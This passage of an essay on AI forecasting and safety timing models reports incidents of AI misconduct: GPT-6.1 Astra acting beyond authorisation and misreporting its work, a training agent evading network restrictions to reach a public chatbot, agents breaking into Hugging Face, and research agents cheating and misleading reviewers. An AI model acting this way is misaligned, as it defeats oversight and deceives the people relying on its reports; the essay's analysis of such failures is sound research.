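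Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead had already used early TasteVal results in August to choose their estimates of how fast AI gains taste. Clark and the AI Futures Project therefore both rely on TasteVal, and treating them as independent sources counts its results twice. METR's report prompted most of the changes of mind in November, so it would also be a mistake to treat each of those changes as separate evidence.

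The forecasting website Metaculus combines estimates from a larger crowd of volunteers, but its milestones are vague. Its dates moved later during part of the period when the AI Futures Project's did. In late July 2026, its list of questions showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with about 1,900. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project had cited a combination of questions from Metaculus and a similar site, Manifold, that gave even odds by 2030. The 2030 and 2032 figures come from different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that the crowd became two years more pessimistic about progress.

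### Whether forecasts improve as the date gets closer

Forecast errors measured in years should shrink as take-off approaches, because less time is left. If progress is twice as fast as a forecaster assumed, an event she expected in twenty years comes ten years early and one she expected in two years comes one year early, but her forecast is off by a factor of two in both cases. A planner comparing the time left with a project's lead time needs that factor to shrink, and there is little sign that it has. In August, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about four years away, and by November it was at most fourteen months away. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was forecasting only eight months ahead when the measurement overtook its forecast.

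In a discussion of the December model, a reader asked AI Futures Project whether another year of data would make its dates more certain. It replied that more data should reduce uncertainty on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if AGI began to look further away, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

Forecasters disagree less than they used to. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021, 11 in January 2024 and 3 in April 2025. They surely converged partly by learning from the same progress. But they also work together and adjust to each other's opinions, and they could be converging on the wrong date.

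Lifland's revisions to his AGI forecast reflected learning rather than noise, but he learned too slowly. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next month should move it today, so her revisions should be hard to predict. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland changed his median date for AGI five times, each time to an earlier one. If earlier and later moves had been equally likely, all five would go in the same direction one time in sixteen. Each year that passes without AGI should also push a median slightly later, which makes five earlier moves a little more surprising.

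Since then the dates have moved later and then earlier again, which looks more like noise. One check is to follow the probability a forecaster gives to one fixed event and add up the squares of its changes, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the answer is known. If the forecaster uses evidence properly, the total will average p(1 − p), where p is her first probability. Suppose, as a rough reading of Kokotajlo's medians, that he gave AGI before 2028 a 45% chance in April 2025, 20% by January 2026 and 50% in November. Those two changes contribute about 0.15, and the final jump from 50% to 0 or 1 will add 0.25. The total will be about 0.40, compared with an average of about 0.25 for someone who started at 45%.

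This doesn't show that Kokotajlo's revisions were mostly noise, because a good forecaster will sometimes exceed the average on a single question. But the whole excess comes from moving the forecast to a later date and then back, and the team said that, at least for the coding milestone, most of the move to a later date came from its new model.

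## Whether a moral specification takes longer than the run to take-off

Someone who can't predict when take-off will start may still be able to tell whether producing a moral specification takes longer than getting from the first young AGI to take-off. If the specification takes ten years and take-off comes three years after the first young AGI, anyone who starts on the specification when that AGI appears will finish seven years too late. Goertzel's plan to build a young AGI and learn from it works only if the run to take-off is longer than the time needed for the specification. Neither he nor his opponents estimated both intervals in years, but there is now some evidence on each.

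### How long the run lasts

The run begins with the first young AGI and ends at onset. The best-known estimate of a similar interval comes from a model Tom Davidson published in early 2023, while at Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, to AI that could readily do all of them. This measures what AI would be able to do, but he expected businesses to take about ten years to hand over nearly as much of the work.

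The estimate depends mainly on how much more effective computation (adjusted for better algorithms) it takes to train AI that can do every task than AI that can do 20% of them, and on how fast companies close that gap. Davidson's best guess was that it takes 10,000 times as much. In the model, companies spend more on chips and research as AI becomes more useful, and AI does a growing share of the research. That automation helps companies close the gap about two and a half times faster.

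Davidson thought effective computation would probably grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. Companies would cross the gap in 5.7 years at the lower rate and in two years at the higher one. He gave a 25% chance that crossing it would take less than a year, a 50% chance of less than three years, and an 80% chance of less than ten, but warned that these probabilities were not robust.

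Onset would probably come before the end of that interval, because Davidson expected AI to automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy. He also estimated the time between AI that could do 20% of AI research and AI that could do all of it. He gave a 30% chance that this would take less than three years and a 70% chance that it would take less than ten, which implies a median of five or six years.

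The length of the run is also linked to its date. Davidson's median estimate was that training AI able to do every task would take 10³⁶ operations with the algorithms of 2020. He gave a 40% chance that the crossing would take less than a year if 10³¹ were enough. An AGI that is easy to build would therefore arrive early and leave people little time to study it.

For a given difficulty of building AGI, however, AGI arrives later when the run is shorter. In Davidson's model, shortening the crossing by two years delays its end by three years, because AI starts helping with research later. The crossing then begins five years later. This gives people who start on a specification today three more years, but leaves people who wait for a young AGI with two fewer.

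Later forecasts imply a similar or shorter interval. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was mid-2028 for an automated coder and about a year later for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Lifland's medians for the two were about three years apart. The difference between medians is only a rough estimate of the interval, and Davidson used a different starting point. Under the group's November forecasts, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would come only months before the later milestone if both arrived in 2027.

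### Which system counts as the first young AGI

Davidson, writing just before OpenAI released GPT-4, thought the AI of the time could not readily do even 1% of the economy's cognitive tasks. By his measure, GPT-4 was almost certainly too weak to mark the start of the run to take-off. It qualifies under a looser definition, because it could discuss almost any subject and its developers could study and retrain it. But it could only do tasks that take a person about four minutes, and it did not keep learning from its users, which Goertzel wanted a young AGI to do.

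The table shows how long the run would be from four possible starting points to each of three onset dates. The first onset date is the date of METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and the other two are possible dates for a SAR.

| First young AGI | Onset October 2026 | Onset July 2027 | Onset July 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.6 years | 4.3 years | 7.3 years |
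| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.2 years | 1.9 years | 4.9 years |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 4.4 years |
| AI agents doing alignment research (August 2026) | 0.2 years | 0.9 years | 3.9 years |

The choice of starting system changes the answer by 3.4 years, slightly more than moving the SAR from 2027 to 2030 does. Someone who thinks no young AGI exists yet has to expect an even shorter run, lasting less than eight months if a SAR arrives in July 2027.

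The right starting point depends on the kind of safety work. Developers could use GPT-4 to study how a model responds to harmful requests, and much of what they learned still applies. But GPT-4 could not work alone for a day, so for research on agents that can, the useful part of the run began in 2025 or 2026.

### What people have already written

The time needed for a moral specification includes the time to write it, get an AI system to follow it, and check that the system does.

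Writing the specification is the part of the work that is furthest along. In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a training method based on a short list of written principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers using those principles, and further training then rewards the answers that an AI judges to fit them best. OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024, which describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude, which gives reasons for its rules and describes the character and values Claude should have.

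Constitutional AI came out three months before GPT-4. Whichever system in the table marks the start of the run, people had some kind of written specification before then. This counts against the idea that writing any usable specification takes decades.

But Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are written for AI that people can still correct. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight even when its own moral judgement disagrees, because training may have given it bad values without anyone noticing. Anthropic expects to revise the document, and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times. Muehlhauser and Helm's genie would enforce its first instructions for ever, so nobody could revise them. Yudkowsky also wanted a first version that could be improved later, but he meant the AI to work out the improvements, whereas the companies rely on people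 to make them. Their documents are therefore good enough only while people can still change the system.

The hard part of writing a moral specification, deciding what an AI should do once nobody can overrule it, is therefore still unfinished. The companies have made it less urgent by asking their systems to obey human oversight in the meantime, which helps only if the systems comply.

### Getting a system to hold to it

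OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and for telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations.

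Rules about authorisation and truthful reporting are among the easiest parts of a specification to write. "Do only what the user has authorised, and report truthfully what you did" fits in one sentence, and writing it doesn't require settling any philosophical questions first. Yet a leading company could not get its next model to follow these rules reliably enough to release it, even though the company's previous model had done better.

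Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", or stopping before the work is finished. But in some tests it also went on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. An agent that keeps going despite obstacles may also ignore limits that people set on purpose. Jain said it was hard to strike the right balance.

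OpenAI kept the underlying model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* describes the company's plan to find the cause of the deception and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1.

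The repair took only seven weeks, but it seems to have been partial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the new model was about as aligned as GPT-6 Astra, but left obstacles out of its reports more often and was more aware of being tested. If so, OpenAI spent the seven weeks getting back to roughly where it had been in early September, with a more capable model.

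### Checking that it does

OpenAI's checks worked for GPT-6.1, catching its problems before release. The checks on GPT-6 Astra were less conclusive. OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model so far, and in OpenAI's own tests it stayed within its authorised scope more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it was also harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. A model can therefore score better on tests of its behaviour while giving people less evidence about why it behaves that way.

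Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out simulated attacks that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's overall verdict did not suggest this, but both results can be true because they come from different situations. For the same reason, no single set of tests can show that a model follows its specification in general.

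Testing before release is also too late for some failures. OpenAI had already added an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. On 20 September, however, an agent still in training, a different model from GPT-6.1, got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

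OpenAI judged that nobody in the field had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. As a seller of AI models, OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate this problem, though by September it also had several embarrassing incidents to explain.

### A four-year plan that lasted ten months

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a deadline for getting AI to follow people's intentions and for showing that it does. Published on 5 July 2023, it announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The company said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the effort.

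The team planned to build a roughly human-level AI that could do alignment research, then run it on a huge scale to solve the rest of the alignment problem. To align that first AI researcher, they would have AI systems help people judge work too difficult to judge alone. They would validate the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model, and by training some models to be misaligned on purpose to see whether their methods caught them. They would consider the plan a success if their evidence and arguments convinced the machine learning and safety communities.

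Most of the work in this plan required a young AGI of a sort to exist first, so its order is closer to Goertzel's than to Yudkowsky's. The plan aimed to make AI follow human intent, so it did not address what a superintelligence should value.

The four years would have ended in July 2027, one of the months for which Lifland and colleagues now forecast a SAR. But Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team about ten months after forming it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised computing power.

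Nobody made a four-year attempt, so the plan can't count as a failed one, but it still gives a rough figure for the lead time. The people who chose four years were optimistic about the problem and expected large resources, yet they still called the goal incredibly ambitious. Four years is therefore better read as an estimate for the case where most things go well. It is a year longer than Davidson's median for his interval and a little shorter than the run from GPT-4 to a SAR in July 2027.

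The end of the team also shows that lead time depends on more than how hard the research is. A planner who estimates that a project will take four years has to consider whether its sponsor will still fund it in the second year.

### Whether AI can do the safety work

Work on the idea behind OpenAI's plan continued after the team ended. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models that already help to develop their successors could help alignment researchers as much. Anthropic published its fullest answer in August.

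In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the results so far, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. A second AI checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

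The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. It was averaged over three to five benchmarks in a way that made it zero if even one showed no improvement. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in technical safety research each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one fault, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do this. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

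The contest was less equal than those figures suggest. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents tried around 150 methods per fault and kept the best. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues read the result as support for dividing the work so that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

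Another of their experiments is more relevant to take-off because it used a weaker model to align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet tried over 50 sets of training data. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

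That saves an impressive amount of time in getting a system to hold to a specification. But Chen and colleagues used the same automated audit to guide the search and to produce the final score, and it covered only the ten faults. They also did not test whether the gains would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a serious gap, because GPT-6.1 got worse at staying within its limits as it got better at finishing its work.

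### What the agents could not do

People had already built benchmarks for all ten faults, so the agents could always measure their progress. After an earlier experiment with similar agents, Anthropic concluded that designing evaluations was replacing proposing and testing ideas as the main bottleneck. If so, AI would shorten the work of getting a system to comply, and checking that it complies would become the slowest part.

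Checking may even get harder. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AIs do the research, their mistakes will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them, because training removes the mistakes that reviewers do catch. The remaining mistakes may look unlike human ones and rest on arguments that people can't follow. Systems that share data and training may also make the same mistakes. If five independent reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all five will miss it 20% of the time, so a team that treated them as independent would be far too confident in its results.

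Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of this affected the reported methods, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent might.

### When the same help speeds up both sides

The usual objection to relying on AI for safety work is that it speeds up capabilities research as well. Suppose the safety work would take S years without AI's help, and the run would take R years at the old pace of progress. If AI makes safety research *b* times as fast, and capabilities research now runs *a* times as fast as before, the safety work finishes in time if S/*b* is less than R/*a*, which is the same as

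*b*/*a* > S/R

Speeding up safety and capabilities research equally therefore doesn't change which finishes first. With OpenAI's four years for S and Davidson's three for R, the speed-up for safety research has to be at least a third larger than the speed-up for capabilities research. If capabilities research runs at 1.9 times its old pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, safety research has to run at more than 2.5 times its old pace.

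Whether a four-year safety project can finish before take-off depends on how much of the work AI can do. The table assumes that AI makes part of the project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, while the run to take-off shrinks from three years to 19 months.

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | Project takes | Compared with the run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 months | 29 months late |
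| 50% | 26 months | 7 months late |
| 67% | 19 months | About even |
| 80% | 13 months | 6 months early |

Two-thirds is a high share for work that includes inventing tests for faults nobody has seen yet. Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had good tests, so their study can't show whether AI will reach that share. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Their agents got feedback after half an hour of training, but some dangerous faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers would need many such runs to see whether a fix had helped.

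Developers could instead lengthen the run by slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were outpacing safety and alignment. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. In the table, a project that AI can speed up by half would need a seven-month delay, and every leading developer would have to take part.

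### Two intervals that have not ended

If a SAR marks the end of the run from GPT-4, the run had lasted three years and eight months by November 2026, and nobody knows how much longer it will last. Work on a full moral specification is also unfinished, and has taken 22 years counting from Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. That is longer than the run from GPT-4 will take if it ends before 2045, so people who say the specification takes longer are probably right in calendar time. But for most of those years only a handful of people worked on it, and they had no capable systems to test their ideas on, so the 22 years are weak evidence of how long a large, well-funded effort would take today.

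A specification that takes longer than the run can still be ready in time if people start it before the run begins. If the specification takes S years and the run takes R, they need a head start of S − R years. If the run takes 4.3 years from GPT-4, a twenty-year specification would have had to start by mid-2007. Yudkowsky started before that, but a head start helps mostly with the writing, because researchers need something close to the real system to finish the other two jobs.

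They also have to repeat much of that work for every new model, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor. For these jobs, we can more directly compare the time a developer needs to repair and check a model with the time until the next one arrives. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and released GPT-6.2 eleven weeks later, and the repair took up to seven of those weeks. If the pace of development doubled and repairs took as long as before, new models would arrive every five or six weeks, and OpenAI would have to either delay each model or release it before finishing the repairs.

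## How to order safety work when the date is uncertain

A safety team has to choose what to do first using whatever forecast it has, and the forecast only needs to be good enough for that choice. A team that would tighten its security against theft whether take-off began in 2027 or 2040 can start without knowing the date. A team choosing between a quick fix and a four-year research programme needs to know whether take-off is likely to be at least four years away, but not the exact year.

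### Work to do early and work to leave until later

Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Global Priorities Project, 2014) gave one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the less clearly people can see what form it will take or how to prevent it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord thought that such specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done closer to the danger.

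Some work is more valuable when it starts early. Correcting a field's direction early prevents more wasted effort, and someone who learns a skill early in her career can use it for longer. New members of a movement can recruit others, and Ord thought an hour of recruiting might well bring in a hundred hours of work later. Research that must be done in many successive stages also needs a head start. Ord was unsure how long, but the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

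Ord therefore recommended that people spend more of the next decade on recruiting, training and choosing a direction, and leave more of the research on particular risks until afterwards. He relied on a survey in which the experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040. That decade ended in 2024, and many forecasts now give much earlier dates, so his reasoning now favours research on particular risks. The problem is also easier to see than it was in 2014, when nobody could study a model that ignored its limits to finish a task, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

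Ord counted saving money as a way to do more later, but savings are useless if take-off comes first. Suppose a funder earns 5% a year, and each year brings a 10% chance that take-off will begin before she spends the money. Each year of waiting multiplies the money's expected value by 1.05 × 0.9, a loss of about 5.5%. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now. Unspent money can also be lost if a funder fails. The FTX Foundation, which the paper named as one of the field's crucial funders, collapsed in November 2022.

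### Why an early date may deserve extra weight

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a reason to prepare for early dates even if they are unlikely. He compares AGI arriving "soon" (within 20 years) with AGI arriving "later" (in 20 to 70 years). If AGI arrives later, many more people will have had time to work on safety, so one more year of research adds little to the total.

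He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the work that goes into it. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, and the value of one extra researcher-year is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total. If the soon case gets 100 researcher-years and the later case gets 1,000, an extra researcher-year is worth ten times as much in the soon case. The two cases would then deserve equal attention if the soon case were a tenth as likely.

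His full comparison has three terms:

value of work for soon ÷ value of work for later = (p_S/p_L) × (n_S/n_L) × (r_L/r_S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how well today's work fits the problem (which allows for nearsightedness), and r is the total work each problem will receive. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. The product of these medians makes extra work on the soon case about 3.3 times as valuable.

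In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, so that anyone who raises the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was three times as much work on the later case as on the soon case. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so new work on the soon case is about two-thirds as valuable as new work on the later case.

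He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude. Even that may be too confident, because the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest answer to each question and about 150 with the highest.

Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid preparing for early dates because they hate looking silly. Someone who prepares for a 1% chance of an early take-off will seem to have wasted her time in 99 cases out of 100, and most people will think afterwards that the chance was never as high as 1%.

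His "soon" period runs until 2035, and few forecasters now think AGI by then is as unlikely as his colleagues did. The argument still applies to shorter periods, such as the next two years compared with the ten after them. But giving extra weight to an early date strengthens the case only for work that can finish by then. A four-year project won't help if it is needed in two years, however few people are working on the problem.

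Ord now worries about the opposite mistake, that people who already work on AI safety may be betting too heavily on early dates. He still thinks governments should prepare more for those dates. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he gave a median of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. His example is a book that takes five years to have much effect. He saw about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive first, which left the book with 80% of its expected value. The book was still the better choice if, given enough time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project. For someone who sees a 60% chance of take-off within those five years, it would have to do more than 2.5 times as much.

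### One year or four

Suppose a team can complete only one of two packages of safety work. The first takes a year and removes half the risk. The second takes four years and removes 90% of it. Either package is useless unless the team finishes it before take-off starts.

The one-year package removes, on average, 0.5 × P(onset after 1 year) of the risk. The four-year package removes 0.9 × P(onset after 4 years). The one-year package is therefore better if

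P(onset after 4 years) ÷ P(onset after 1 year) < 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56

| Forecast | P(onset after 1 year) | P(onset after 4 years) | Ratio | One-year package removes | Four-year package removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 37.5% | 27% |
| Late | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 48.5% | 72% |

The ratio is the chance that take-off won't begin in the next three years, given that it hasn't begun after the first. The planner can ignore the first year because neither package would be ready if take-off began then. If the chance of onset is the same every year, she only has to decide whether it is above or below about 18%, because at 18% the chance of three years without take-off is 0.82³, or about 0.55.

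If the yearly chance is constant, 18% puts the median date about three and a half years away. Two forecasters with medians eight and thirty years away would therefore both choose the four-year package, so they don't need to agree on the date first. But Lifland's 2026 revision would have changed the choice. When he moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about four years away to at most fourteen months, the ratio fell from 0.59, which slightly favours the longer package, to 0.17 or less.

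The median is enough to choose between the packages only if the yearly chance of onset is constant. In that case, a median three years away gives a ratio of 0.5, which favours the one-year package. But a forecaster with the same median might see an 80% chance that onset is more than one year away and a 46% chance that it is more than four years away. Her ratio is 0.575, so the four-year package is slightly better.

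When the ratio is near the dividing line, choosing the wrong package only slightly reduces the amount of risk removed. For example, if the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.45, the ratio is 0.50, and a planner who wrongly chooses the four-year package removes 40.5% of the risk instead of 45%.

She can also work out how much a better forecast would help. Suppose she thinks the two forecasts in the table are equally likely to be right. The four-year package is then the better choice, removing 49.5% of the risk on average. If she could find out immediately which forecast was right, she would choose the better package for that forecast and remove about 55% on average. But if finding out took six months and the team did nothing in the meantime, the gain would shrink from about 5.5 percentage points to about 1.5.

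She might instead choose the plan whose worst possible regret is smallest. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview from July, lists this among common planning mistakes, and the example shows why. If she chooses the one-year package and take-off begins after four years, she removes 40 points less risk than she could have. If she chooses the four-year package and take-off begins in the second year, she removes 50 points less. She would therefore choose the one-year package whatever the forecast, and under the late forecast she would lose an average of 23.5 points by doing so.

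### What the example leaves out

The most important assumption is that the team can't do both packages. Suppose it could finish the one-year package and then spend four more years raising the total from 50% to 90%. Starting with the one-year package is then better if the chance of onset in years two to four is more than 0.8 times the chance of onset in year five. Almost any forecast meets that condition, including both in the table. So the date matters most when doing one package rules out the other, perhaps because a sponsor will fund only one or because they need different staff.

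The example also treats early and late take-offs as equally dangerous. An early one may be worse because people will have had less time to prepare. Under the late forecast, though, a take-off in years two to four would have to be almost four times as dangerous as a later one for the one-year package to be the better choice.

The decision also depends on what other teams are doing. If several are already doing the quick work, another team would add less by joining them and may do more good with the four-year package, even under the early forecast. Other teams and funders may also change their plans in response. For example, a sponsor who sees that someone has taken on the long project may decide not to fund a second.

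Finally, the longer package becomes more attractive if a half-finished project is useful, or if take-off is slow enough that work finished after onset still helps. It also becomes more attractive if help from AI shortens the four years of research by more than it brings onset forward.

### A plan ordered by capability

*The Checklist* (2024) arranges a much larger set of tasks by what AI can do instead of by date. Samuel Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote it as his own view of what a leading AI company would have to accomplish, and stressed that Anthropic had not committed to any of it. He divided the tasks around the point when AI could take over any job people can do remotely, including AI research. Bowman thought that if such AI was possible, companies would probably build it this decade, and that much more capable systems could follow within months or years.

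The first of his three chapters covers the time before AI reaches that level, and contains most of the work. The company has to stay near the front of the field because researchers need to study the strongest models. It has to align AI well enough to use it for research, and build safeguards outside the model that would stop it from doing serious harm even if it tried. It should also have tests ready for each level of danger before its models reach the level below, because good tests take many attempts to develop.

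In the second chapter, AI does much of the research, and people use it to work out how to align systems far more capable than themselves. They have to finish before the third chapter, when AI is broadly superhuman. Bowman listed no tasks for that chapter because he hoped none would be left.

This order lets people start work without agreeing on a date, but Bowman still wanted forecasts of when each danger would appear and when each protection could be ready. His tests, like the companies' capability thresholds, can't be set without an estimate of how fast AI will progress. He pointed out that a warning can come too early as well as too late. An unnecessary pause would be very expensive and would make people less likely to believe the next warning.

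Two years later, some of the work in the second chapter has begun, but much of the work in the first is unfinished. Anthropic's AI agents have found training methods that reduce known faults, but the company was still strengthening its defences against theft in November 2026. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog said researchers were unlikely to understand alignment thoroughly enough in time, and even less likely to know whether they had succeeded.

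Bowman's most urgent request to people outside Anthropic was for trusted, independent organisations that could judge the company's safety claims. METR has since done some of this work, though Anthropic's redactions made METR's conclusions hard to check.

The plan depends heavily on how long the second chapter lasts. Bowman expected it to begin gradually and warned that it might end abruptly. A reader who replied to *The Checklist* on the Alignment Forum put more weight on buying time. This reader wanted more than three years between the arrival of AI that people could trust to take over the safety work and the point when competition forced them to build much more capable systems.

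### Choosing the date instead of predicting it

If developers can slow down, planners can ask when take-off should begin, as well as when it will. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when it should begin if only the interests of people alive today count. He compares launching superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it arrives safely and keeps everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 expected without it.

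Whether to delay the launch depends on how much safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. On Bostrom's figures, each person has about a 1-in-40 chance of dying during a year's delay. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, another year's delay is worthwhile when safety work lowers that risk by about a tenth, to 18%. At a risk of 50%, removing less than 3% of that risk would be enough. At 5%, safety work would have to cut the risk almost in half. In Bostrom's simpler models, the best delay is therefore usually less than ten years, and often zero.

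Bostrom then allows for safety research to speed up once AGI exists. Researchers would learn a lot in the first weeks or months of studying it, and progress would stay fast for about another year before slowing. In many cases the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This resembles Goertzel's view that people learn most from a working AGI.

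Bostrom also considers the case where researchers can test the system during the pause. The best plan is then a rule that moves the launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This rule depends on how safe the system tests, unlike a company's capability threshold, which depends on what the system can do.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on whose interests count. For someone who also cares about future generations, a safer start may be worth a few decades of delay, and Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that their interests could justify very long delays. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would extend lives so much also has less reason to hurry. If it would add only 20 years, the 97% limit falls to about 33%.

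The model also treats the launch as a single event that somebody controls. Bostrom acknowledges this simplification, but it matters a great deal for recursive self-improvement because a company could keep an AGI from the public and still use it to build a more capable successor. Its researchers would then no longer be studying the most dangerous system. A pause in Bostrom's sense would have to cover the company's own research. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

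### The pauses of 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down enough for safety work to catch up, and hoped to gain an extra year or two. In the earlier example, the team's four-year package removes 27% of the risk on average under the early forecast. A two-year delay in onset would raise that to about 50%, the same as the one-year package, which the team would then be certain to finish.

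The pauses so far have been much shorter. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its next model for at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by then, and that smaller research projects have continued. Even if Anthropic's delay pushed onset back by the full six weeks, the four-year package would gain only about one percentage point.

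One company's delay may not postpone take-off if a rival gets there first. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan website's hostile account of Amodei's second essay, reports his estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, American companies alone could not delay for two years without losing their lead, so China would probably have to slow down too.

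Amodei therefore wants Congress to set a speed limit. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on more capable models, though the model may do safety work during that time. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. If each generation of AI has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, while a 14-day wait allows 26.

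A legal wait would do little to slow research that takes a year per generation, but would matter much more if AI cut that time to a few weeks. It would also set a minimum time for each round of improvement, and Ord's proof shows that such a minimum rules out runaway growth to infinity. Progress could still be very fast if each round brought a large gain, and companies could keep using older models during the wait.

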